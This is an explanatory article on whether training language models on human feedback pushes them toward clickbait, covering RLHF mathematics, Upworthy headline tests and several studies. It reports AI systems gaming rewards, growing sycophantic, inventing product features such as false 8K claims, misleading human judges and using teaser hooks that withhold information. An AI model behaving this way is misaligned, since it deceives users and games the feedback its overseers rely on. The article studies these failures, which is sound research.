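# Does Training on Human Feedback Push Language Models toward Clickbait?

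## Clickbait tone and the kinds of human feedback used in training

Clickbait is text, most often a headline, written mainly to make people click on a link. The word comes from online publishing, where many sites earn their money from advertisements and so depend on visits. Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in several stages, and the later ones use human feedback, meaning any human judgement of a text or reaction to it. If people favour text that grabs their attention, a model trained on their feedback might come to write like a clickbait headline. Whether that happens may well depend on how the developer collects the feedback, because a click, a thumbs-up and a considered rating measure rather different things.

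Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. A plain answer would be:

> Boil a large egg for six minutes, then put it straight into cold water so that the yolk stops cooking.

The same advice as clickbait might run:

> You've been boiling eggs wrong your whole life! 🥚 Six minutes. That's it. You'll get the most incredible yolk you have ever tasted. But one tiny mistake ruins almost every soft-boiled egg, and it happens after you turn off the heat. Want to know what it is?

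The clickbait version gives the right time and is more than twice as long, but it contains less information. It leaves out the cold water, so the reader has to send another message to find out about it.

### Features that a reader can check

Clickbait tone is wording meant to catch or hold attention beyond what the content warrants. Intent is an awkward criterion for a language model, and for journalism too, since readers see the headline but not the motive. Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025) ran into this problem in *Te Ahorré Un Click* when they labelled 3,500 tweets from Spanish-language news media. They define clickbait as deliberately leaving out part of the information to raise curiosity, but for the labelling they dropped "deliberately" and checked only whether the text enticed people to click by omitting something that the context did not make obvious.

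The omission creates a curiosity gap, in which the text hints at information but withholds it so that the reader clicks or asks for more. Recognizing one takes some knowledge of context. In June 2020, a headline reported that an unnamed golfer had tested positive for coronavirus during a PGA Tour tournament. Mordecki and colleagues do not count it as clickbait, because the positive case was itself the news. They do count a headline from that November about an unnamed Real Madrid player, because by then matches went ahead despite positive tests and readers needed the name. With rules like these, people can evidently agree on what a curiosity gap is, at least in headlines. Three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.825 (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), while earlier work had reported values from 0.36 to 0.73 for yes-or-no labels.

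A single word often creates the gap. *Tabloids in the Era of Social Media?* (2017) gives the example "This Twitter User Says She Was Suspended After Criticising Taylor Swift", where "this" points forward to a name that appears only in the article, a device linguists call forward reference. The egg answer does the same with "one tiny mistake".

A curiosity gap need not involve a lie. One headline in the Spanish collection invited readers to find out the day's unofficial dollar rate in Argentina, and the article gave it as 145 pesos. A teaser ending can also be truthful. This is a closing line in a chatbot's answer that hints at information it withholds, to prompt another message (the habit at issue in a 2026 dispute over ChatGPT). The advice about cold water is good, but the chatbot could have given it at once.

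*Stop Clickbait* (Chakraborty, Paranjape and colleagues, 2016) compared 7,500 clickbait headlines from sites such as BuzzFeed and Upworthy with 7,500 headlines from Wikinews, whose contributors follow a style guide. The clickbait headlines used hyperbolic words such as "gut-wrenching" and "breathtakingly", which hardly occurred in the Wikinews headlines. They also used punctuation like "!!!", stock phrases like "Will Blow Your Mind", and "you" to address the reader. Nearly 22% of them had contractions such as "they're", compared with 0.6% of the Wikinews headlines. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) lists similar features from earlier work, including exclamation marks, questions, numbers and forms of "you".

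These counts deserve some caution. Mordecki and colleagues object to datasets that take clickbait from one set of outlets and ordinary headlines from another, because the two groups then also differ in subject and house style. Those differences could partly explain the gap in contractions. Chakraborty and colleagues found that clickbait headlines used shorter words but were longer than other headlines, averaging 10 words against 7, which doesn't fit the popular picture of clickbait as short, punchy sentences. A clipped rhythm or an emoji is therefore at most supporting evidence of clickbait.

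Definitions of clickbait also differ in how much they cover. Mordecki and colleagues define it by the curiosity gap alone and treat sensationalism separately. Under their definition, a headline about a crocodile eating two sharks is startling but isn't clickbait, because no key information is missing. This definition suits headlines, which always have an article behind them. But a chatbot's answer can oversell its content without withholding anything, so clickbait tone in answers also includes superlatives, exaggerated promises and emotional charge. This broader definition is less precise and depends more on the qualifier "beyond what the content earns", because a superlative may be true.

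### Sycophancy, warmth, length and formatting

Several other chatbot habits can be mistaken for clickbait, though none of them withholds information or promises more than it delivers. Sycophancy is flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. A chatbot is being sycophantic, even in plain prose, if it agrees when the person with the egg insists that twelve minutes gives a runny yolk. Adding "I hope breakfast turns out well" is warmth. Going on for 400 words about altitude and egg sizes is long-windedness, and breaking a single sentence of advice into headings and bullet points is a formatting habit.

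The habits can occur together, and flattery may also keep someone talking, but researchers who measure manipulative or unhealthy chatbot behaviour tend to count them separately. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how users perceive such behaviour, has separate scenarios for padding out an interaction, excessive flattery and simulated intimacy. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores chatbots' answers to real users' messages on nine requirements, with separate checks for flattery, deference to the user, displays of emotion and "engagement hooks". This last category is much wider than teaser endings, since it covers any tactic for prolonging the conversation, encouraging return visits or fostering emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for.

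Their results give a practical reason for the separation, since a single score for "engaging" behaviour would have obscured a fall in one habit and a rise in another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, imitated human speech patterns less often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. But when users seemed to take it for a person, its rate of failing to disclose that it was an AI was 16.3 percentage points higher.

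Preference training can also visibly change a model's style without producing clickbait. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prints two answers to the same question from models in the Tülu 3 family. The model trained only on example answers wrote four paragraphs of prose. The model that also had preference training covered similar ground at greater length, with numbered points, bold labels and separate parts for applications and challenges. It used no teasers, exclamation marks or "you". One pair of answers proves little about models in general, but a reader who noticed only the showier style could easily have mistaken it for clickbait.

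### How feedback enters training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast amount of writing from the web. That writing presumably includes plenty of clickbait, so later training would only have to make the style more frequent, not teach it from scratch.

The developer then trains the model to imitate written examples of good answers (instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning). Next, the model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer. A separate program, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score new answers by predicting which ones people will prefer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model (now called the policy) writes answers, receives scores from the reward model and shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well. A KL penalty, a term in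 the training objective, keeps the policy close to the model it started from, which limits how far it can change to raise its score.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its best-known early version was OpenAI's InstructGPT. Lambert reports that OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to skip the separate reward model by training the language model directly on the pairs, so the preferred answers become more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

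Current recipes have more steps. Tülu 3 went through instruction tuning on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs, and then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. By 2026 some developers were training several specialist models and merging their skills into one model. The companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish their full recipes. So when a commercial chatbot's tone changes, outsiders often cannot tell whether the cause was preference training, another training stage, or just a new system prompt (the instructions the operator places before the conversation).

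### Kinds of feedback

"Human feedback" covers sources that have little in common beyond a person somewhere in the process.

| Feedback | Who gives it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Readers of headlines, emails and advertisements | That someone opened the link, before seeing what was behind it |
| Hearts and thumbs | People using a chatbot, when they care to react | A quick response to one answer |
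| Anonymous votes | Visitors to a public website who compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them | Which answer the visitor liked better |
| Paid ratings | People recruited to compare or score answers | The rater's own preference |
| Judgements under written guidelines | Annotators with instructions from the developer | How well an answer meets the developer's criteria |
| AI judges | A language model standing in for people | A guess at what people would choose, or a verdict under written principles |

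*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveys 95 papers that use human feedback to steer language models. Almost all the papers that trained large language models on feedback relied on crowdworkers. Some papers took feedback from sites such as Reddit, whose users became raters without knowing it. In others, people wrote principles and a model applied them. Kirk and colleagues add that researchers who never rate an answer still influence the feedback by writing the annotators' guidelines.

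*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, reserves the term RLHF for systems with three parts: human preferences, a reward model trained on them, and a policy optimised against that reward model under a KL constraint. This definition excludes a headline-writing model trained directly on click counts and a chatbot judged only by another language model. Evidence from such systems is relevant to what happens when developers optimise text for people's reactions, but it bears less directly on the training that produced the familiar chatbots.

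When people give their feedback affects what clickbait can gain. A click comes before the reader has seen the article, so a headline loses nothing by withholding information and may attract the click that way. Someone who compares the two egg answers side by side sees both in full and can notice that one leaves out the cold water. Standard RLHF also scores one answer to one prompt, and as Lambert explains, the answer does not determine the next prompt. A teaser ending therefore gets no reward for the extra message it provokes, and it raises the score only if the rater happens to like the line itself. Training on session length or return visits would be different because the extra message is part of what the developer measures.

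Even careful comparison doesn't fully protect against clickbait, though. Lambert mentions a known bias in which the opening of an answer influences the choice too much, which would help a catchy first line more than a teaser at the end. The people who write the annotation guidelines could ask annotators to mark such lines down, but only if they think of the problem. Lambert's remark about sycophancy, that such biases often fall outside the criteria a developer thinks to give its annotators, seems to apply here too.

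### The three links

Human feedback pushes a model towards clickbait only if people favour such text when they judge it, the reward model learns this preference, and training amplifies it.

People may click on clickbait without liking it. Chakraborty and colleagues describe readers as usually disappointed by what they find, and built a browser extension that lets people block such headlines. The same person may click on one clickbait headline and later block similar ones, so a model trained on clicks will differ from one trained on blocks.

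The reward model is trained only on the answers and the raters' choices, without their reasons. Some early work let labellers express their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that even this was reduced to a simple choice of one answer over the other. If raters choose livelier answers more often, for whatever reason, the reward model may learn to reward liveliness itself. But it can only learn from contrasts that occur in the data. Developers prefer to collect comparisons on answers from the model they are training or a close relative, and if that model seldom writes teasers, the data will contain little evidence of what raters think of them.

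Amplification means that the model writes such text more often after training, possibly far more often than the raters' mild preference would suggest. For sycophancy, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how a bias in people's comparisons can give agreeable answers a higher learned reward, and how training then increases the agreement. In its computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration considered. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) starts from the same premise, that a reward model can absorb raters' biases and training can enlarge them, and applies it to shifts in the raters' own state.

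So the mechanism is real, but it reinforces whatever people's choices favour, and people who like being told they are right may not like cliffhangers. The claim about clickbait therefore needs its own evidence at each step. Ratings of lively and plain answers can test which kind people prefer, and a reward model's scores can show whether it has learned that preference. Comparing a model's answers before and after training tests all the steps together, but if the tone has changed, the comparison alone will not show which step was responsible.

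## How a slight preference for attention-grabbing text could grow in training

Under the standard mathematics of RLHF, a preference so slight that raters might not notice it can make a style such as clickbait several times more common in a model's writing. But an equally slight preference against the style can make it nearly vanish, so this argument alone gives no reason to expect clickbait.

### From choices to rewards

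Many reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the results of paired contests into a score for each contestant. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, it reads:

> P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

P(A beats B) is the chance that a rater prefers A, r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. P(A beats B) depends only on the difference between the rewards. It is 50% when they are equal and about 73% when A's reward is higher by 1. Developers train the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

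The formula can also be used to calculate the reward gap from raters' choices. Suppose raters compare many pairs of otherwise equally good answers. In each pair, one answer ends with a teaser, and raters choose that answer 55% of the time. The reward gap is then the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

### From rewards to the trained model

In the reinforcement learning stage, the developer looks for the policy that maximises

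> average reward − β × KL

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started from. It is the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the answers that the policy writes. The number β (beta) sets how heavily training penalizes moving away. Rafailov and colleagues include this penalty because the reward model is accurate only for text like its training data, and because the policy might otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

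The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

> new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is any answer to the prompt, r(y) is its reward, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. In outline, moving a little probability onto an answer adds that answer's reward, but it also adds a penalty, which is larger the further the answer already exceeds its old probability. At the optimum the net gain must be the same for every answer, since otherwise shifting probability between answers would still bring an improvement. So the logarithm of new over old probability equals the reward divided by β, plus a constant shared by all answers. Direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model, aims at the same optimum.

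If the starting model ends 2% of its answers with a teaser, the odds of a teaser are 2 to 98. With a reward gap of 0.20 and β at 0.1, training multiplies these odds by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4, which raises the share of answers with teasers to about 13%. Halving β to 0.05 raises the factor to about 55 and the share to about 53%.

| Raters choose the teaser version | Reward gap | Share of teasers at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.05 |
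|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 54% | 99% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 13% | 53% |
| 50% | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

The figure of 7.4 is the raters' odds, 55 to 45, raised to the tenth power, because dividing the reward gap by a β of 0.1 multiplies it by ten. (The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, so a developer who rescales them needs a different β to get the same result.) The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, regardless of whether the preference behind the move is harmful. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, in reinforcement learning generally, maximising average reward is what pulls a policy towards a few high-scoring outcomes. The KL term only counteracts this pull, so developers have to tune it carefully.

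### When the growth does not happen

This idealised example assumes that the paired answers differ in only one feature, that the reward model reproduces the raters' 55% preference exactly, and that training finds the perfect optimum. In practice, a preference this small is easy to miss. With 100 comparisons, the standard error on a figure of 55% is about five percentage points, so by chance the reward model could fail to learn the preference, learn the opposite one, or learn one that raters don't have.

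Even under ideal conditions, the argument fails if raters dislike teasers. If raters choose the response with a teaser 45% of the time, the share of teasers falls from 2% to 0.3%, and a stronger dislike would nearly eliminate them. Collections of ratings such as PRISM give some evidence about whether real raters choose teasers more or less than 50% of the time.

Other qualities can also outweigh the preference. A teaser that withholds the advice about cold water leaves the answer incomplete, so assuming "all else equal" favored it. If raters' dislike of the omission lowers the reward by 0.30 and the lively ending raises it by 0.20, the net gap is −0.10, and at β = 0.1 the teaser's share drops below 1%.

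The starting rate also matters, because this kind of training multiplies the existing rate of teasers. A model that writes one teaser in 10,000 answers would write about seven in 10,000 after the same training at β = 0.1, and hardly anyone would notice. Stopping training early has a similar effect to a large β, because the policy moves only part of the way to the optimum. With the earlier starting rate, the optimum at β = 1 has only 2.4% teasers.

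If teasers vary in quality, they can become more common even when their average reward is slightly lower than that of plain answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, distinguishes weak optimisation, where the average reward of a behaviour determines whether it grows, from strong optimisation, where a few very high-scoring examples can determine it. Suppose nine teasers in ten win 55% of their comparisons with plain answers, while the tenth is irritating and wins only 10%. Very weak training would then make teasers rarer, because the average teaser has a slightly lower reward than a plain answer. At β = 0.1, however, their share still rises from 2% to about 12%, because the policy drops the irritating kind and writes more of the others. Raters who punish the worst clickbait can therefore still make clickbait more common if they mildly reward a more skilful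 version.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour sycophancy. For each of a set of questions in which a user voiced a mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then drew several answers from a model and kept only the one with the highest score, which imitates the pressure of training. As they increased the number of answers, agreement became more frequent on the questions where the reward favoured it and less frequent on the others. This supports the general mechanism, including its ability to run in reverse, but the study tested agreement with false beliefs, not attention-grabbing text. The same procedure would work for matched answers with and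 without teasers.

### Judgements in the moment and on reflection

A style that becomes more common because raters like it may be an improvement if people still like it after thinking it over. It is reward hacking if training raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Meta encountered reward hacking when it trained a chatbot on heart reactions, and clickbait that disappoints its readers would be another example.

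Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) formalize this worry for online platforms in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They open with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who refills the bowl, thinking the guest wants more, may be making things worse, though refilling a bowl of salad would be fine. They model a person as two decision-makers, an impulsive one that reacts to the item at hand and a considered one that looks ahead, and they count only the considered one's preferences as what the person really wants.

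In the model, someone browses a stream of posts or videos. After each item, the impulsive side takes the next one with probability p, whatever the considered side prefers. Kleinberg and colleagues call this probability the content's "moreishness". On average, the person sees p/(1 − p) more items after the considered side has had enough, using time that could have been better spent.

Suppose, for illustration, that an item is worth 1.5 to the considered side, that the same time spent elsewhere is worth 1, and that the considered side wants five items on average. With no moreishness, the person sees five items and gains 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. If p is one half, there is one wasted item, so the session grows to six items and the gain falls to 1.5. At 2.5 wasted items, the session reaches 7.5 items and the gain is zero. With any more, the visit is a net loss, and the person, who can foresee this in the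 model, stops coming.

A platform that raises only moreishness and watches session length will see steady improvement until users abruptly quit. Sessions are longest right at that point, where the visit is worth nothing to the user. The platform in the model wants to make users happy and takes longer sessions as a sign that it has. Kleinberg and colleagues also say that engagement and welfare can rise together, as they do when the content gets better, and that more absorbing content may also be more valuable up to a point. The platform can't tell from session length alone which of these is happening.

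A teaser ending is moreish in this sense, and a developer who trained a chatbot on the number of messages would be in the same position as the host with the chips. Standard RLHF avoids this problem because it doesn't count the extra message that a teaser prompts. The two-sided model is a theory that relies on convenient assumptions and doesn't measure anyone's behaviour.

People may also misjudge an answer without any lapse of self-control, because they can't yet know how the advice will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would learn to exploit this in training. In its main setting, a shop chatbot advised customers on three products, such as televisions. The chatbot could see the full table of features, some of them marked as unspecified, but customers had to ask about them. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution.

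The feedback came from simulated customers, played by the language model Llama 3.1 70B. In one version of the training, the customer compared two pieces of advice right after the conversation. In the other, the customer first learned something about the outcome, such as whether the product they had bought met their requirement, before choosing between them. Liang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three advice settings (the shop, restaurant recommendations and course advising) and trained small Llama models on them.

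With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the advice fell. In one example, the model trained this way told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The model trained with hindsight said that none of the three had it.

The researchers then tested both kinds of model with 200 people recruited online, again in the shop setting. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The utility score in the table is −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it is the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the highest score is 1.

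| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer either model. This strongly supports the idea that ratings given in the moment can miss what people care about, although the setting made that easy to show. Customers could not check the chatbot's claims before rating it, and nobody lost real money.

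Liang and colleagues describe the result of the training as a "positive illusion", in which the chatbot invents or exaggerates good points and omits or plays down bad ones. The exaggeration fits the definition of clickbait tone used here, but the omissions do not create a curiosity gap, because the chatbot hid them instead of advertising that something was missing, as a teaser does. Still, hindsight feedback should help against teasers too. Someone who asks for the promised tip and finds it trivial, or finds that it should have been in the first answer, is likely to mark the answer down.

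### The dispute over misleading answers

The judges in the shop experiment were simulated and could not check the facts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) make a bolder claim, that ordinary RLHF makes models better at convincing real people of wrong answers. They distinguish three rewards. The true reward reflects what the developer wants, here a correct answer. The human reward reflects what people with limited time approve of, and the training reward is an automatic imitation of the human reward. If people fall for confident rhetoric, the training reward may favor it too, and a model that learns to exploit this will then fool people as well.

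The researchers tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems. For the stories, a model picked one of two answers and argued for it. One reward model used in training had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, and another from people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the model was rewarded when its code passed the two simplest tests. After training, 35 experienced readers, who could consult the story, had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

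After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved and people accepted more of the wrong answers. With the Arena-based reward, they accepted 70.2% of wrong answers about stories, up from 46.7%, and 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

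In 2026, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll challenged this interpretation in an ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had meant to build on the experiment, but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The code was cutting the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models were not given the story at all. The model being trained could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models could not identify it, so training could improve little except how persuasively the model argued.

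Fluri and his co-workers re-ran the version with the Arena-based reward, giving both models the full story. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they withheld the missing information again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This seems to conflict with their statement that the two information problems fully explain the reward hacking. The newer model or the different prompting evidently contributed, but they did not separate the effects of the two.

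Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design. They said that human judges with little time cannot check every answer against a long text, so a reward model without the story imitates realistic supervision, and that shortened inputs are common when computing power is scarce. They still describe the misleading behaviour as unintended. Their defence has some merit, since plenty of real feedback comes from people who don't check. But a rater who can skim a story for three minutes has more information than a reward model that isn't given it, and the original paper did not mention either restriction.

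The ICLR Blogposts re-examination covers only one of the three training set-ups and did not repeat the study with people. It found that the code for the programming experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but it did not re-run the training. The original measurements therefore still show how those particular models affected readers and programmers, but they are poor evidence of how often RLHF misleads people when the reward model and the policy both have the information they need.

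Neither side disputes that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Fluri and his co-workers say this has already happened in commercial products through training on user feedback, which they distinguish from the annotators' judgements used in standard RLHF. The experiment is most relevant to clickbait where the person giving feedback cannot see the promised content, as when a reader clicks on a headline.

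## Models trained on clicks: headlines, subject lines and advertisements

Readers click on a headline before they see the article, so a model trained on clicks is rewarded for headlines that attract readers, even if the article then disappoints them. If human feedback leads to clickbait anywhere, it should do so here. Such a model learns first from which words people click on.

### What readers click on

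The best evidence comes from Upworthy, an American website that became famous for clickbait soon after its launch in 2012. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site showed the most promising ones to randomly chosen visitors and counted the clicks. The Upworthy Research Archive holds the results of 32,487 such A/B tests from January 2013 to April 2015.

In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of the tests, with 53,699 headlines. They compared headlines for the same story by click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click. In a headline of average length (15 words), each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the rate by 2.3%, and each positive word, such as "love" or "beautiful", lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so at the average rate of 1.39%, one more negative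 word would add about three clicks per 10,000 views.

An effect this small could still matter in training. The average headline had about 3,800 views. If two otherwise equally attractive headlines had that many views each, the one with an extra negative word would get more clicks about 55% of the time. A reward model that learned only which headline won would pick up the same slight preference that made teasers several times more common in the earlier example. (With 100,000 views each, the negative headline would win about 73% of the time, although readers would care no more about the word than before.)

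The effect of emotional words on clicks depended on the emotion. Robertson and colleagues found that sad words raised the click-through rate, words expressing joy or fear lowered it, and the result for anger was inconclusive. A model trained on these clicks might well write gloomier headlines, but the training would be unlikely to make them more effusive.

Withholding information also helped, up to a point. Of nine earlier experiments on headlines with a curiosity gap, two found that such headlines attracted more readers, three found fewer, and four found no clear difference. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, suspected that the size of the gap explained the conflicting results. They scored Upworthy's headlines by how concrete the words were, on a scale where "tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62, and compared the headlines within each of 8,977 tests.

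In the 8.7% of tests where all the headlines were already very vague, the more concrete ones got more clicks. In the 50.9% of tests with the most concrete headlines, the vaguer ones did better, and in the remaining tests concreteness made no clear difference. At the concrete extreme, the statistical model predicts a click-through rate of 1.17% for a vaguer headline and 1.06% for a more concrete one. Training on these clicks would therefore push a model towards vaguer headlines much of the time, but not towards headlines that hardly mean anything.

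Concreteness is only a rough proxy for a curiosity gap, since a headline full of concrete words can still omit the key fact. Upworthy's visitors may also have had an unusual taste for vague headlines. Many tests compared one piece of clickbait with another. For example, "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer" lost to "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me", but that result is little evidence of how a plain summary would have done.

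Some familiar features of clickbait put readers off. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, found that Upworthy headlines with a question mark tended to get fewer clicks than versions without one. In one pair, a headline that named Batman and ended with "What gives?" had a click-through rate of 0.27%. The other headline left out the superhero's name, didn't include a question, and had a rate of 1.20%.

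Jung and An, of the company Sigmine, also asked a language model with 8 billion parameters which headlines it would click on. It favoured headlines phrased as questions and picked the actual winner in only 53.7% of the pairs. A survey in *LOLA* (2024), another study of Upworthy's tests, showed that people also find the task hard. Training the same model on the click records raised its accuracy to 85.5% and removed its preference for questions, in this respect correcting its overestimate of clickbait's appeal.

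Jung and An left out tests created between late June 2013 and early January 2014 because the archive's creators reported in 2024 that randomisation in that period was faulty. Robertson and colleagues published before that correction, so their figures may include affected tests.

### A reward for sensational headlines

In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) deliberately trained a program to write sensational headlines. They first trained a scorer to distinguish headlines that drew many comments on the Chinese news website Tencent News from headlines written by a summarising program. The human feedback was therefore comments, not clicks, and the scorer could succeed partly by recognising machine-written text. On 100 headlines that people had labelled, the scorer was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

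The researchers then used the score as the reward for a headline generator. When training only maximised the score, the result was reward hacking, and the generator produced unnatural phrases that people would be unlikely to click on. One headline, which scored 0.99996 out of 1, read in translation, "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction".

A common remedy is to mix two training objectives in a fixed ratio, so that the generator raises its score and also imitates headlines written by people. Imitation has a similar purpose to the KL penalty, since both keep the text close to normal language. Xu and colleagues let the ratio change from one training example to the next:

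> loss = (1 − s) × reward loss + s × imitation loss

Training minimizes the loss, in which s is the scorer's rating, from 0 to 1, of the human-written headline for the same text. If that headline is already sensational, with a rating of 0.9, imitation gets 90% of the weight. If it is dull, with a rating of 0.1, imitating it would teach the generator to be dull, so the reward gets 90% of the weight. Most of the human headlines had low ratings, so the reward got about 76% of the weight on average. The generator still produced a few unnatural phrases, a problem the researchers solved by dropping headlines with ratings below 0.1 from the training data.

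For each headline, ten annotators said whether it was sensational and ten said whether it was fluent. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for 50 articles.

| Source of the headlines | Sensational | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising program | 42.6% | 80% |
| Reward and imitation in a fixed ratio | 51.8% | 79.4% |
| Reward and imitation in a changing ratio | 60.8% | 79.4% |
| People | 57.8% | 80.6% |

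The new method clearly beat the summarising program, but its three-point lead over people could easily be chance.

Xu and colleagues list curiosity gaps, questions, numbers, emotional words and appeals to the reader among the clickbait devices the trained generator had learned. In one of their hand-picked examples, the generator put "In Serious Trouble!" in front of the summarising program's statement that a Nikon camera produced black spots in photographs. In others, it wrote "10 laws of leadership that you cannot think of" and turned a headline about the trap of India's economic recovery into "Will India become the next China?"

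So reinforcement learning can produce clickbait when the reward favors it. The experiment doesn't show that a reward based on clicks would favor the same kind of headline. The generator learned to write questions, for instance, but questions reduced clicks at Upworthy.

### Subject lines at Nextdoor

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, emails its users individual posts they might like. The subject line used to be the first few words of the post, for example "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". ChatGPT's alternative, "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", had only 56% of the old line's click-through rate.

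Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Let AI Entertain You*, attribute this to ChatGPT's line looking like a marketing phrase. Also, unlike ChatGPT's line, the old one happened to break off before saying what the petition was for, so readers who wanted to know had to open the email.

The company then used clicks to choose between the two kinds of subject line. It sent different users different subject lines for the same post, and kept the posts where the click-through rates differed by more than 10%. This gave about 50,000 training examples, and ChatGPT's line had won in 40% of them. The company trained a small GPT-3 model on these examples to predict the winner, which it did with 67% accuracy. For each new post, this reward model scored ChatGPT's line and the opening words, and the company used the one with the higher score as the email's subject line.

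This method, called best-of-N or rejection sampling, uses the feedback only to select from the generator's outputs and does not change the generator itself. Zeng and colleagues also tried training a generator on the winning lines. The reward model usually rated the results favorably, but most of the favorably rated lines were identical to the opening words of the post, so the company did not use this generator.

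The online tests measured sessions, or visits to Nextdoor, against the old subject lines:

| Subject line | Change in sessions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes its own line | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT copies a phrase from the post | −2.8% |
| Reward model chooses between the copied phrase and the opening words | +1% |

The last version also raised weekly active users by 0.4%. Using the reward model to choose from more candidates brought no clear further gain.

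Zeng and colleagues say that the reward model helps keep out misleading, clickbait-like lines, but they didn't measure tone. In one of their examples, the reward model correctly ranked "Good morning neighbors" below a line about a boyfriend who had left and taken the only car. That line is more emotional, but it is also far more informative, and its words came from the user's post.

Any curiosity gaps in the new lines came at least partly from the company's instructions. The company told ChatGPT to copy the most interesting phrase without changing a character, which prevented invented claims. But it also asked for a line that "brings curiosity" and recommended cutting long phrases before the last part. The example answer in the prompt was "Yesterday, my son found a dog barking at ...". An outsider might have attributed such endings to the training on clicks, although the company had asked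 for them.

### Advertisements on Facebook

Meta, Facebook's parent company, used clicks to train the model that writes the text. Its tool for advertisers suggests other versions of an advertisement that a person has written, and the advertiser can accept, edit or ignore them. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built AdLlama, a new model for this tool.

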